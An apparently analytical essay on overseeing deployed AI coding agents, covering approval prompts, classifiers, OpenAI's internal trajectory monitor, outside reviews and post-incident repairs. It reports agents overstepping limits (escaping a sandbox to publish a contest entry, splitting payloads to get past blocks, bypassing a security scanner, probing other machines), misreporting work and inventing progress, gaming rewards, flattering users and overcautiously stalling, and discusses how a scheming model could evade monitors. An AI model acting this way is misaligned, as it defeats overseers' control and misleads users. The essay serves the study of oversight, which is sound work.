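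Human supervision can also help when the danger appears on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, oversight helped people avoid the manipulative designs but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

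### Asking less often

With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, each decision took 33 seconds, so 100 requests would take 55 minutes. Few developers would accept that for routine commands, and their attention would probably fade long before the end. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that referring more actions to a person can make a guard less safe, because routine requests use up the attention needed for a dangerous one.

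Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose the number of prompts explains the entire fall from 17% to 5%. Then, late in a long session, a system that asked about only a few suspicious actions would do better than one that asked about everything, provided it flagged at least 30% of the dangerous ones (5/17). A classifier that blocks 89% of such commands could presumably do that. But the person would still approve most of what it referred to them, so blocking is safer whenever the user can do without the action.

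Developers also say they want fewer and better-timed questions. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, 11 of whom preferred to be consulted at key milestones. In the larger survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to check in when instructions were ambiguous. The main reason developers gave for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), while only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

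Most of the errors by auto mode's classifier were about what the user had agreed to, which the user can settle by answering a specific question. "Should I delete these 40 customer records from the live database?" is much easier to answer well than a prompt that shows only the command, but the software can produce that question only if it has identified the database as live.

People can also oversee an agent before and after it acts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient oversight and took shortcuts, such as treating passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their hidden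 faults to escape notice when reviewers take that shortcut.

Companies can't count on users to choose the right level of scrutiny for each kind of work. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and security work, explained only 2.1%. A company that wants people to check irreversible actions closely therefore has to build that check into the product. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even in auto mode, but users can follow that advice only if they recognise such a change before the agent makes it.

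## Monitoring records from deployed agents and outside reviews

If nobody stops a harmful action before it runs, a company may discover it later by reading the session record. The record shows the agent's whole trajectory, which a permission prompt doesn't, but reviewers usually read it too late to prevent the damage. Some companies now publish results from this monitoring. These results come from real work instead of tests, but they include only the problems that a person or a model detected.

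### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to monitor the coding agents its staff use. Those agents can reach some company systems, read the code behind OpenAI's safeguards and sometimes try to change it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each session after it ends, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Within 30 minutes, the monitor gives the session a category and a severity level, and people then review the suspicious cases.

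The monitor therefore receives much more information than auto mode's classifier, which never gets the agent's prose or the results of its tool calls. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mostly from custom or local setups.

Over five months, the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which is at most one in 20,000 if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims.

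In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and assembled a payload in small steps so that no single step looked wrong, then switched to an approach that respected the restriction. A filter that judged each step alone could easily have allowed all of them. OpenAI concluded that its models were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions to finish a task, but found no sign of motives beyond the task.

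### What an absence of alerts can show

The absence of top-level alerts could mean that no serious cases occurred or that the monitor missed them. If serious cases arise independently and the monitor detects a fraction d of them, the chance of no alerts is e^(−λd), where λ is the expected number of cases over the five months. With 95% confidence, λ is at most about 3/d. This upper limit is about three cases if the monitor detects 90% of them, 30 if it detects 10%, and 300 if it detects only 1%. Even 300 cases in 20 million trajectories would be fewer than one in 60,000. The record is therefore good evidence that serious misbehaviour is rare, if the monitor has a reasonable chance of recognising it.

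That condition is least likely to hold for scheming. A model that had information about the monitor and was trying to evade it would search for a method that worked, and could then use it every time. d could then be close to zero, which would make the limit on λ useless.

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. Its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real deployment in several ways. If OpenAI published how many red-team attacks its staff had staged, anyone could compare that number with the red-team alerts and calculate the share that the monitor missed, at least for attacks of that kind.

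OpenAI also reported that the monitor flagged every interaction employees had reported separately, and found others they hadn't. This is a weak test because employees report what they notice, and those cases are probably easier for a monitor to detect too. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees reported ten of the obvious ones. If the monitor caught all 20 obvious incidents and 16 of the subtle ones, it would have flagged everything employees reported and found 26 more incidents, but missed 64 of the 100.

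Having few reports also makes the monitor's miss rate uncertain. If employees reported ten incidents and the monitor caught all ten, it could still plausibly miss as many as 26% of incidents of that kind.

In a public discussion of the system, a reader asked how OpenAI had tested it against attacks designed to evade detection. A researcher who works on the monitor replied that the agent would first have to devise such an attack. The researcher expected the monitor to catch this planning, because current models seem unable to control what appears in their chain of thought. Another reader worried that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. The researcher agreed this was a concern and said OpenAI checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

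These answers are reasonable for current models, but they depend on reasoning that people can read and that reflects what the agent is planning. OpenAI's researcher said that testing what happens when a model learns to disguise its reasoning is a high priority. Using several monitors helps less if they share blind spots, as models from the same company often do.

METR later tested OpenAI's internal monitoring and found gaps. OpenAI says it has since patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the patches, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). METR also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring. The March figure covered an earlier period and only coding traffic, so the two figures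 don't conflict, but they show how much a coverage figure depends on which traffic a company counts.

### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Anthropic has used monitoring records to compare manual approval with auto mode in Claude Code. It examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. Anthropic also ran a controlled study, but the paid testers had nothing at stake.

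A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of any harm, with 7 representing damage such as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

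The comparison is informative because the harm was real, but the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Calculating the rate of harm across all sessions also requires knowing how often the pipeline flagged sessions in each mode, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it flagged 10 in every 10,000 manual sessions and 26 in every 10,000 auto mode sessions, each mode would have about 0.6 sessions with serious unrequested harm per 10,000, and auto mode's apparent advantage would disappear. The advantage would remain if the pipeline flagged both modes equally often.

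Users also chose their own mode, and those who switched on auto mode, which wasn't yet the default, may have differed from the rest in skill or in the work they were doing. Users who follow Anthropic's advice will manually approve high-stakes production changes, where the most serious accidents can happen. This could make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to do damage and could hide some of auto mode's benefit.

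"Manual approval" doesn't mean that a person reviewed every action, either. Many users have rules that let broad classes of shell commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in manual sessions may come from actions that nobody was asked to approve. The comparison is fair for a company choosing a default setting, because it measures how people use each mode in practice, but it is weaker evidence of how well careful review works. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data.

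I think the result makes it more likely that auto mode is safer for typical users, mainly because it agrees with the controlled study. Anthropic could get much stronger evidence by assigning the mode at random and grading a random sample of all sessions, including unflagged ones.

Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a customer, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as evidence that auto mode provides useful protection without slowing legitimate tasks. But at the 0.4% false-block rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 checked calls would have about a 10% chance of a false block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. The number of blocks is therefore informative only if someone checks how many were correct.

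### What developers objected to

Independent researchers have far fewer records, but they can study several companies' agents at once. For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected publicly shared developer logs of 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026 and included work with Cursor, Claude Code and Codex.

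The researchers counted an episode of misalignment only when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 searched each session for such episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of the findings because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

The most common complaint, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction about how to work. Some violations were serious, such as unauthorised changes to cloud systems that risked losing user data. Others were overcautious, such as asking for confirmation after the developer had said not to. Agents misread what the developer wanted in 27% of episodes and misreported their own work in 23%, for instance by claiming that tests had passed when they hadn't. In 10%, they went beyond the request, sometimes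 by treating a question as permission to change the code. An episode could fall into more than one of these groups.

In about 90% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust, and another 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, about one for every 1,900 sessions. In most of these, an agent crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting unsaved work. The count is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched the experts' in only 64% of the cases used to check them. It also leaves out damage the developer never noticed or never mentioned to the agent.

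Tang and colleagues found a visible resolution in 9% of episodes. In 91% of those, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% it corrected itself. These figures may understate agents' ability to notice their own mistakes, because an error the agent fixed before anyone complained would usually not count as an episode.

The researchers also compared agents inside a code editor with agents run from the command line. Developers tend to work closely with the agent in an editor and to delegate larger tasks from the command line.

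| | Code editor | Command line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Episodes per turn | 0.132 | 0.051 |
| Episodes in which the agent broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Episodes with faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Damage that affected the wider project | 12.7% | 31.0% |
| Damage that affected outside systems | 1.6% | 7.8% |

The last two rows are shares of the episodes that caused damage. Developers objected less often per turn on the command line, but when damage occurred, it more often reached beyond the immediate code. The lower rate of objections may mean that command-line agents made fewer mistakes, or that developers noticed fewer of them. The logs can't show which, so a company that treats falling complaints as a sign of safety could be mistaken.

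Tang and colleagues argue that developers have kept the damage small by correcting agents as they go, and that this protection is unlikely to last as agents work for longer in the background. The difference between the two settings fits that argument but doesn't prove it, because people also use the command line for different jobs, such as deploying software. The sample probably overrepresents early adopters and leaves out private company projects, where agents may have access to more valuable systems.

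From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per turn fell, while broken instructions and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Because the total shrank, these problems did not necessarily become more common. The growth in the share of false reports may also partly reflect the larger number of command-line sessions in later months, since it wasn't statistically clear within either setting alone. The share of broken instructions did rise in both. One explanation the researchers suggest is that training rewards working code more than respect for a developer's limits. If so, better coding ability will reduce total complaints more than it reduces the kind that matters most to oversight.

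### What a model provider can see

A company that supplies a model to other businesses has access to far more activity, but it may not be able to tell which actions belong together. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. It could not reliably link separate requests into sessions for agents that customers had built on its API, so it analysed their individual tool calls instead. Monitoring whole sessions of those agents is therefore mostly left to the customers, who may have less experience with it.

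Claude estimated that 80% of these tool calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that a person was involved in some way in 73%. Involvement was lower for the most complex work (67% of calls), where the agent has the most room to go wrong, than for the simplest (87%). Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review the work later, which Anthropic can't observe.

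People have also been leaving agents alone for longer. The 99.9th percentile turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. From August to December 2025, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The most natural explanation is that Claude needed less help, but Claude also judged whether each task had succeeded, so an error that both it and the user missed would count as a success that needed no intervention.

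### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviewers can examine whether a company's private records support its public conclusions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It supported this with separate claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and widespread misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less widespread problems. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if misalignment were both unknown and pervasive.

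On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

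This reasoning matters more for future agents than the conclusion that risk was low. If agents have caused no catastrophe because they aren't capable of one, their clean record is weak evidence that the guardrails around them work. Reassurance based on limited capabilities also weakens as those capabilities grow. Anthropic's own report lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

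METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. This danger is different from misalignment, but any safety case based on limited capabilities depends on the company noticing when models are no longer so limited.

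The two reviews had very different levels of access. Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions in response to its comments. For the November review, METR received extensive non-public data as well as a private version of the report.

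Giving reviewers more access did not let readers see more of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, explains that METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might reach a different conclusion if they could examine it.

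Reviews of this kind aren't always so heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those noted in the report. The subject may explain the difference, because evidence about how fast a company's research is progressing is more useful to competitors than evidence about whether its agents obey their limits.

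Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to be accountable without publishing information that would help malicious actors or competitors. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand Anthropic's systems as well as the company does.

Preparing records for outside reviewers can expose gaps in a company's own searches before the reviewers read anything. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, and that staff discovered the set in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic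 then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review 9.2 million of them, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This search is much stronger evidence than the first, but it began by selecting transcripts with signs of internet access, so it could easily have missed serious misbehaviour that stayed inside Anthropic's own systems.

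## Before-and-after evidence: what feedback from deployment repaired

After a company finds a failure in its records, it has to fix it and check that the fix worked. The best check compares the system's behaviour before and after the repair on cases the engineers didn't use while making it. OpenAI and Anthropic both published results from such repairs in the summer of 2026, but only Anthropic's included cases the engineers hadn't used. Training directly on users' reactions, another form of feedback, has both fixed faults and created them.

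### The model that OpenAI paused

The long-running model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was in limited, monitored use inside OpenAI when it began to act outside its limits. In July 2026, OpenAI described two examples of behaviour that its existing evaluations had missed.

In one case, the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which tell entrants to submit on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour getting around its sandbox's restrictions, then published the entry. OpenAI quickly closed the entry. The leak did little damage, but it couldn't be undone because other contestants had already read the entry, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

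In the other example, the model was given a problem and noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model found a way past it. The model was open about this in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning.

The scanner failed because it judged each action by itself. Suppose a permission check refuses to let a coding agent delete some records. Each of the agent's next ten steps may look like ordinary maintenance, and only the earlier refusal shows that they lead to the same deletion. A monitor of whole trajectories therefore needs the user's instructions, the limits in force, the refusals so far and the steps taken since. It judges what outcome the steps are likely to lead to and whether the user would approve of it.

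OpenAI paused access to the model and made four repairs:

- Staff turned the observed failures into new evaluations, with tasks closer in length to real ones.
- They found that models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained this one to retain them.
- They built a monitor that reads the evolving trajectory for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm.
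- They made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every miss low in severity. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

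### What the replay can show

OpenAI published neither the size of the replay set nor any rates. If the set contained 20 serious actions and the monitor caught all 20, the true miss rate for actions of that kind could still be as high as 14%. The engineers already knew about these failures and had presumably studied them while designing the monitor, so the replay is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of failure.

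The comparison with the old safeguards may also overstate the improvement. OpenAI notes that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because of chance and because staff can't rebuild the environment perfectly. Suppose the old safeguards caught half of such actions at random, and staff built the replay set from the actions the safeguards missed. The old safeguards would have caught none of these the first time but would catch about half on a rerun, without any repair. Replaying the set with both the old and the new safeguards would remove this bias, but OpenAI reports only the replay with the new ones.

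The severity grades are also open to question. In one of the misses, the model started a second copy of the coding agent with its permission checks off, which the task didn't require. In another, it explored its user's other live machines without a good reason and tried and failed to reach other employees' machines. In a third, it ran a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out. These actions may have done little damage, but in the last two cases something other than the monitor limited the damage. A grader who scored what each action would have done if it had succeeded might have rated them higher.

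The quiet weeks after access resumed are encouraging, but as with OpenAI's March record, their value as evidence depends on how much the monitor misses. OpenAI also made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less.

The episode is much better evidence for the practice of monitoring and pausing than for the new monitor. OpenAI noticed the behaviour while few people had access, and took away a tool that its staff valued. It did not say that it had decided beforehand what would trigger a pause, so it could easily decide not to pause next time.

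### Did the urge to overstep go away?

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but thought the repairs left the main problem in place because the safeguards mostly caught the model's attempts without removing its motive to make them. He found it hard to believe that the model had just forgotten its limits, and thought it was putting finishing the task above following its instructions. He wrote that repeatedly patching "the marginal issue" is dangerous because a more capable model will find gaps that nobody anticipated. He also worried that further training might teach the model to hide its misbehaviour.

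The contest entry partly supports him. The model had two conflicting instructions about where to post, so a memory lapse could explain why it chose GitHub, but not why it spent an hour getting past a sandbox.

OpenAI argues that limited access let it find these problems while they were still easy to fix, and that no fixed set of tests would have found them all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, accepts that safeguards such as monitoring can't replace good alignment as capabilities increase, and sets the goal of models so well aligned that they never trigger these safeguards. Mowshowitz supports monitoring as an extra layer around a model that is plausibly aligned already. He and OpenAI still disagree about whether to keep using a model that isn't.

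The July repairs also covered only part of OpenAI's activity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after a separate and more serious incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It acknowledges that monitoring had focused on the uses OpenAI considered riskiest and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI estimated that the expanded monitoring would use about 20% of the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In the same month, Mowshowitz quoted the journalist Alex Heath as saying that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

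Evidence on the motive itself came with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier public model. This comparison can show whether OpenAI's newer training produces fewer violations, but not how the July repairs affected the paused model.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tried to get past a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
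| Looked for a way round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during a very hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious flags in simulated internal coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the tests in the first two rows after it had finished training Astra, so the training can't have targeted them. It based the security exercise on the Hugging Face incident but did not train Astra on copies of it. These results suggest a more general improvement and are evidence against the most pessimistic view, that each repair fixes only the cases that prompted it.

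The improvement is uneven. Attacks disappeared in the exercise modelled on a known incident, but serious flags in ordinary coding tasks fell by only about half, and flags for searching out credentials became more frequent. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated security challenges in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra seems to respect stated limits much better than limits it has to infer, and people delegating a long task will leave many limits unstated.

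Astra is more likely than Sol to recognise that it is being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which also examined Astra, found signs of this awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way. In the coding simulation, the rates were 9.6% for Astra and 2.8% for Sol. With tasks in which either model showed such awareness excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness that appears in the written reasoning doesn't explain the fall.

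Astra also reveals less in its chain of thought, which is a bigger problem for the coding figures because the monitor relied on that reasoning to assign flags. Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the monitor was less than 47% as likely to catch serious misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol (34/73), the true rate would not have fallen. On ordinary work, the drop in detection is probably smaller than that, because OpenAI finds that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without the reasoning. Deliberately poor work and other subtle misbehaviour are harder to recognise that way.

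So Mowshowitz was right that OpenAI restored access without showing that the tendency to overstep had weakened. The Astra results suggest that training can weaken it, but that such progress may be harder to confirm in the next generation of models.

### Attacks that Anthropic never saw

Anthropic's repair of auto mode is a smaller case with better evidence. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The three sets of attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and threats related to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment. Apollo then retested the classifier with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

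Anthropic reports that the improved classifier caught about half of the held-out attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the shared and held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Held-out cases matter because an engineer can always fix the known ones. Suppose a classifier misses 12 of 100 attacks and its developers write a rule for each of the 12. It will now score perfectly on those 100 attacks, even if new attacks succeed as often as before. Telling a general improvement from a list of exceptions requires attacks that the developers haven't read, and OpenAI's replay had none.

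If the classifier originally missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, catching half of those would remove six misses, and missing 2% of the 88 it used to catch would add nearly two. That would leave a miss rate of about 8%. If the shared and held-out sets were also the same size, the miss rate on the shared attacks would be about 6%. On those assumptions, most of the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, as the infrastructure argument implies it would.

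Anthropic gave no false-block rate for the strengthened classifier, so part of the gain might come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. It also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points. The held-out attacks came from the same testers in the same fortnight as the shared ones, so they probably resembled them more than another team's attacks would. Johann Rehberger's later attack on auto mode suggests that a classifier can generalise well to one team's new attacks and still fail against someone else's.

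Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) gives no rates, but it identifies design questions that a list of patched attacks would not answer. One is when a monitor should step in. Blocking a risky change as soon as the agent writes it will stop much work that would never have caused harm, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the change gives the monitor fewer chances to act. Another is what counts as informed consent from a user whose task runs for days. Apollo plans to repeat this kind of red-teaming when companies release new monitors or when models become riskier, which would also show whether a repair still works when the model changes.

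### Training on approval

In these two repairs, people decided what had gone wrong before anyone changed the system. A company can skip that step by turning users' reactions into a reward, so that training makes well-received behaviour more common. In April 2025, OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

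This can happen even if nobody removes the main reward. Suppose training gives the main reward a weight of 1 − w and user ratings a weight of w. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply's total is 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3w, so training favours the flattering reply once w exceeds about 0.29.

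OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried it liked it, but their approval was partly measured by the same kind of rating that had helped cause the fault, so the test was unlikely to reveal it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

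OpenAI responded quickly. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block releases over faults in behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users, so a very large number of people were exposed even in those few days.

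Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still finds the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, because a complaint often points to a definite fault, while praise may only mean the user enjoyed the reply. A rating also covers only one moment. In its first explanation, reproduced in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback.

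### An agent trained on its users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has applied the same idea to its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company collects users' responses to the agent, converts them into rewards and trains a new version. Cursor tests each version for serious regressions before releasing it, and can release a new one as often as every five hours.

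The method brought modest gains. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These signals are better than a thumbs-up because a developer who keeps an edit has usually found it useful. But they still come from users' behaviour, and during training the agent learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work.

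Cursor originally discarded examples in which its agent, Composer, issued an invalid tool call. Because these calls never lowered its reward, Composer learned to issue them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so an unwanted edit could lower its score but a question could not. Asking is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward kept driving edits down even where asking served no purpose. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling and changed the reward. A company that counted questions as a sign of caution would have recorded the same trend as an improvement in safety.

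Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object, and each attempt serves as a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that users notice, but they can't object to steps they don't notice, such as an agent reading a private file on the way to a correct answer or using a credential nobody meant it to have. If the finished work is good, the reward may even reinforce those steps.

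Longer tasks will probably make this worse. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Cursor expects future agents to work in the background and return every few hours or less often. Jackson and colleagues expect the feedback to become rarer but clearer, since the user will judge a complete result. That should help with code quality, but a judgement of the result covers less of what the agent did to produce it.

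### Using reactions to find unknown failures

Users' reactions can also guide a search for misalignment. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI applies to past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it. A model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and checks whether ChatGPT did something that might explain the change. Other steps group the findings into patterns. OpenAI uses the change in mood only to choose which conversations to examine more closely, not as a reward in training.

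ChatGPT was about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models in conversations where the mood worsened. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, without making clear whether to delete entire rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without confirmation or a backup, and the user complained of losing everything. In another, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, and invented progress reports while the user waited for hours. Finding these faults didn't require anyone to know in advance what to search for.

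The method will miss many violations even if the model recognises every one it reads. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. A search limited to conversations where moods worsen would miss about 82% of all violations. It works least well for faults that please users. Someone whom GPT-4o flattered into a bad decision may leave the conversation happier, so the search would tend to overlook flattery, a fault that ratings helped to create. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at diagnosing problems, but they can't diagnose problems in conversations that the search doesn't select.

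OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to search for unwanted behaviour without relying on users' moods. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. It uses the new responses to predict how often unwanted behaviour will occur, then compares those predictions with what happens after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour predicted in 15 cases per 100,000 might occur in 10. In a retrospective test, the method detected a fault that OpenAI called calculator hacking, in which a model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but presented this as a web search.

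The same method produced the coding comparison between Astra and Sol. OpenAI first tried it on agents using 120,000 recorded sessions from its own staff. Another model imitated the responses of files, websites and other tools. When the imitating model had enough information about the original environment, a model trying to identify the real session did no better than chance.

OpenAI's simulation is a strong way to check common faults, because the company records a forecast that later evidence can contradict. It is much weaker for rare faults, since OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The simulation also replaces only the last turn of each conversation, so it can't show how a new model would have behaved in earlier turns, or how users would change their requests with a more capable agent.

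### Signals that repair, please or conceal

The effect of a user's reaction depends on what the company does with it. If a user complains that an agent deleted the wrong rows, staff can read the record, establish that the agent never checked what the user meant, and build a test for that fault. If the complaint only lowers the agent's reward, training will favour anything that reduces complaints, whether that is checking what the user meant or deleting rows the user is unlikely to miss.

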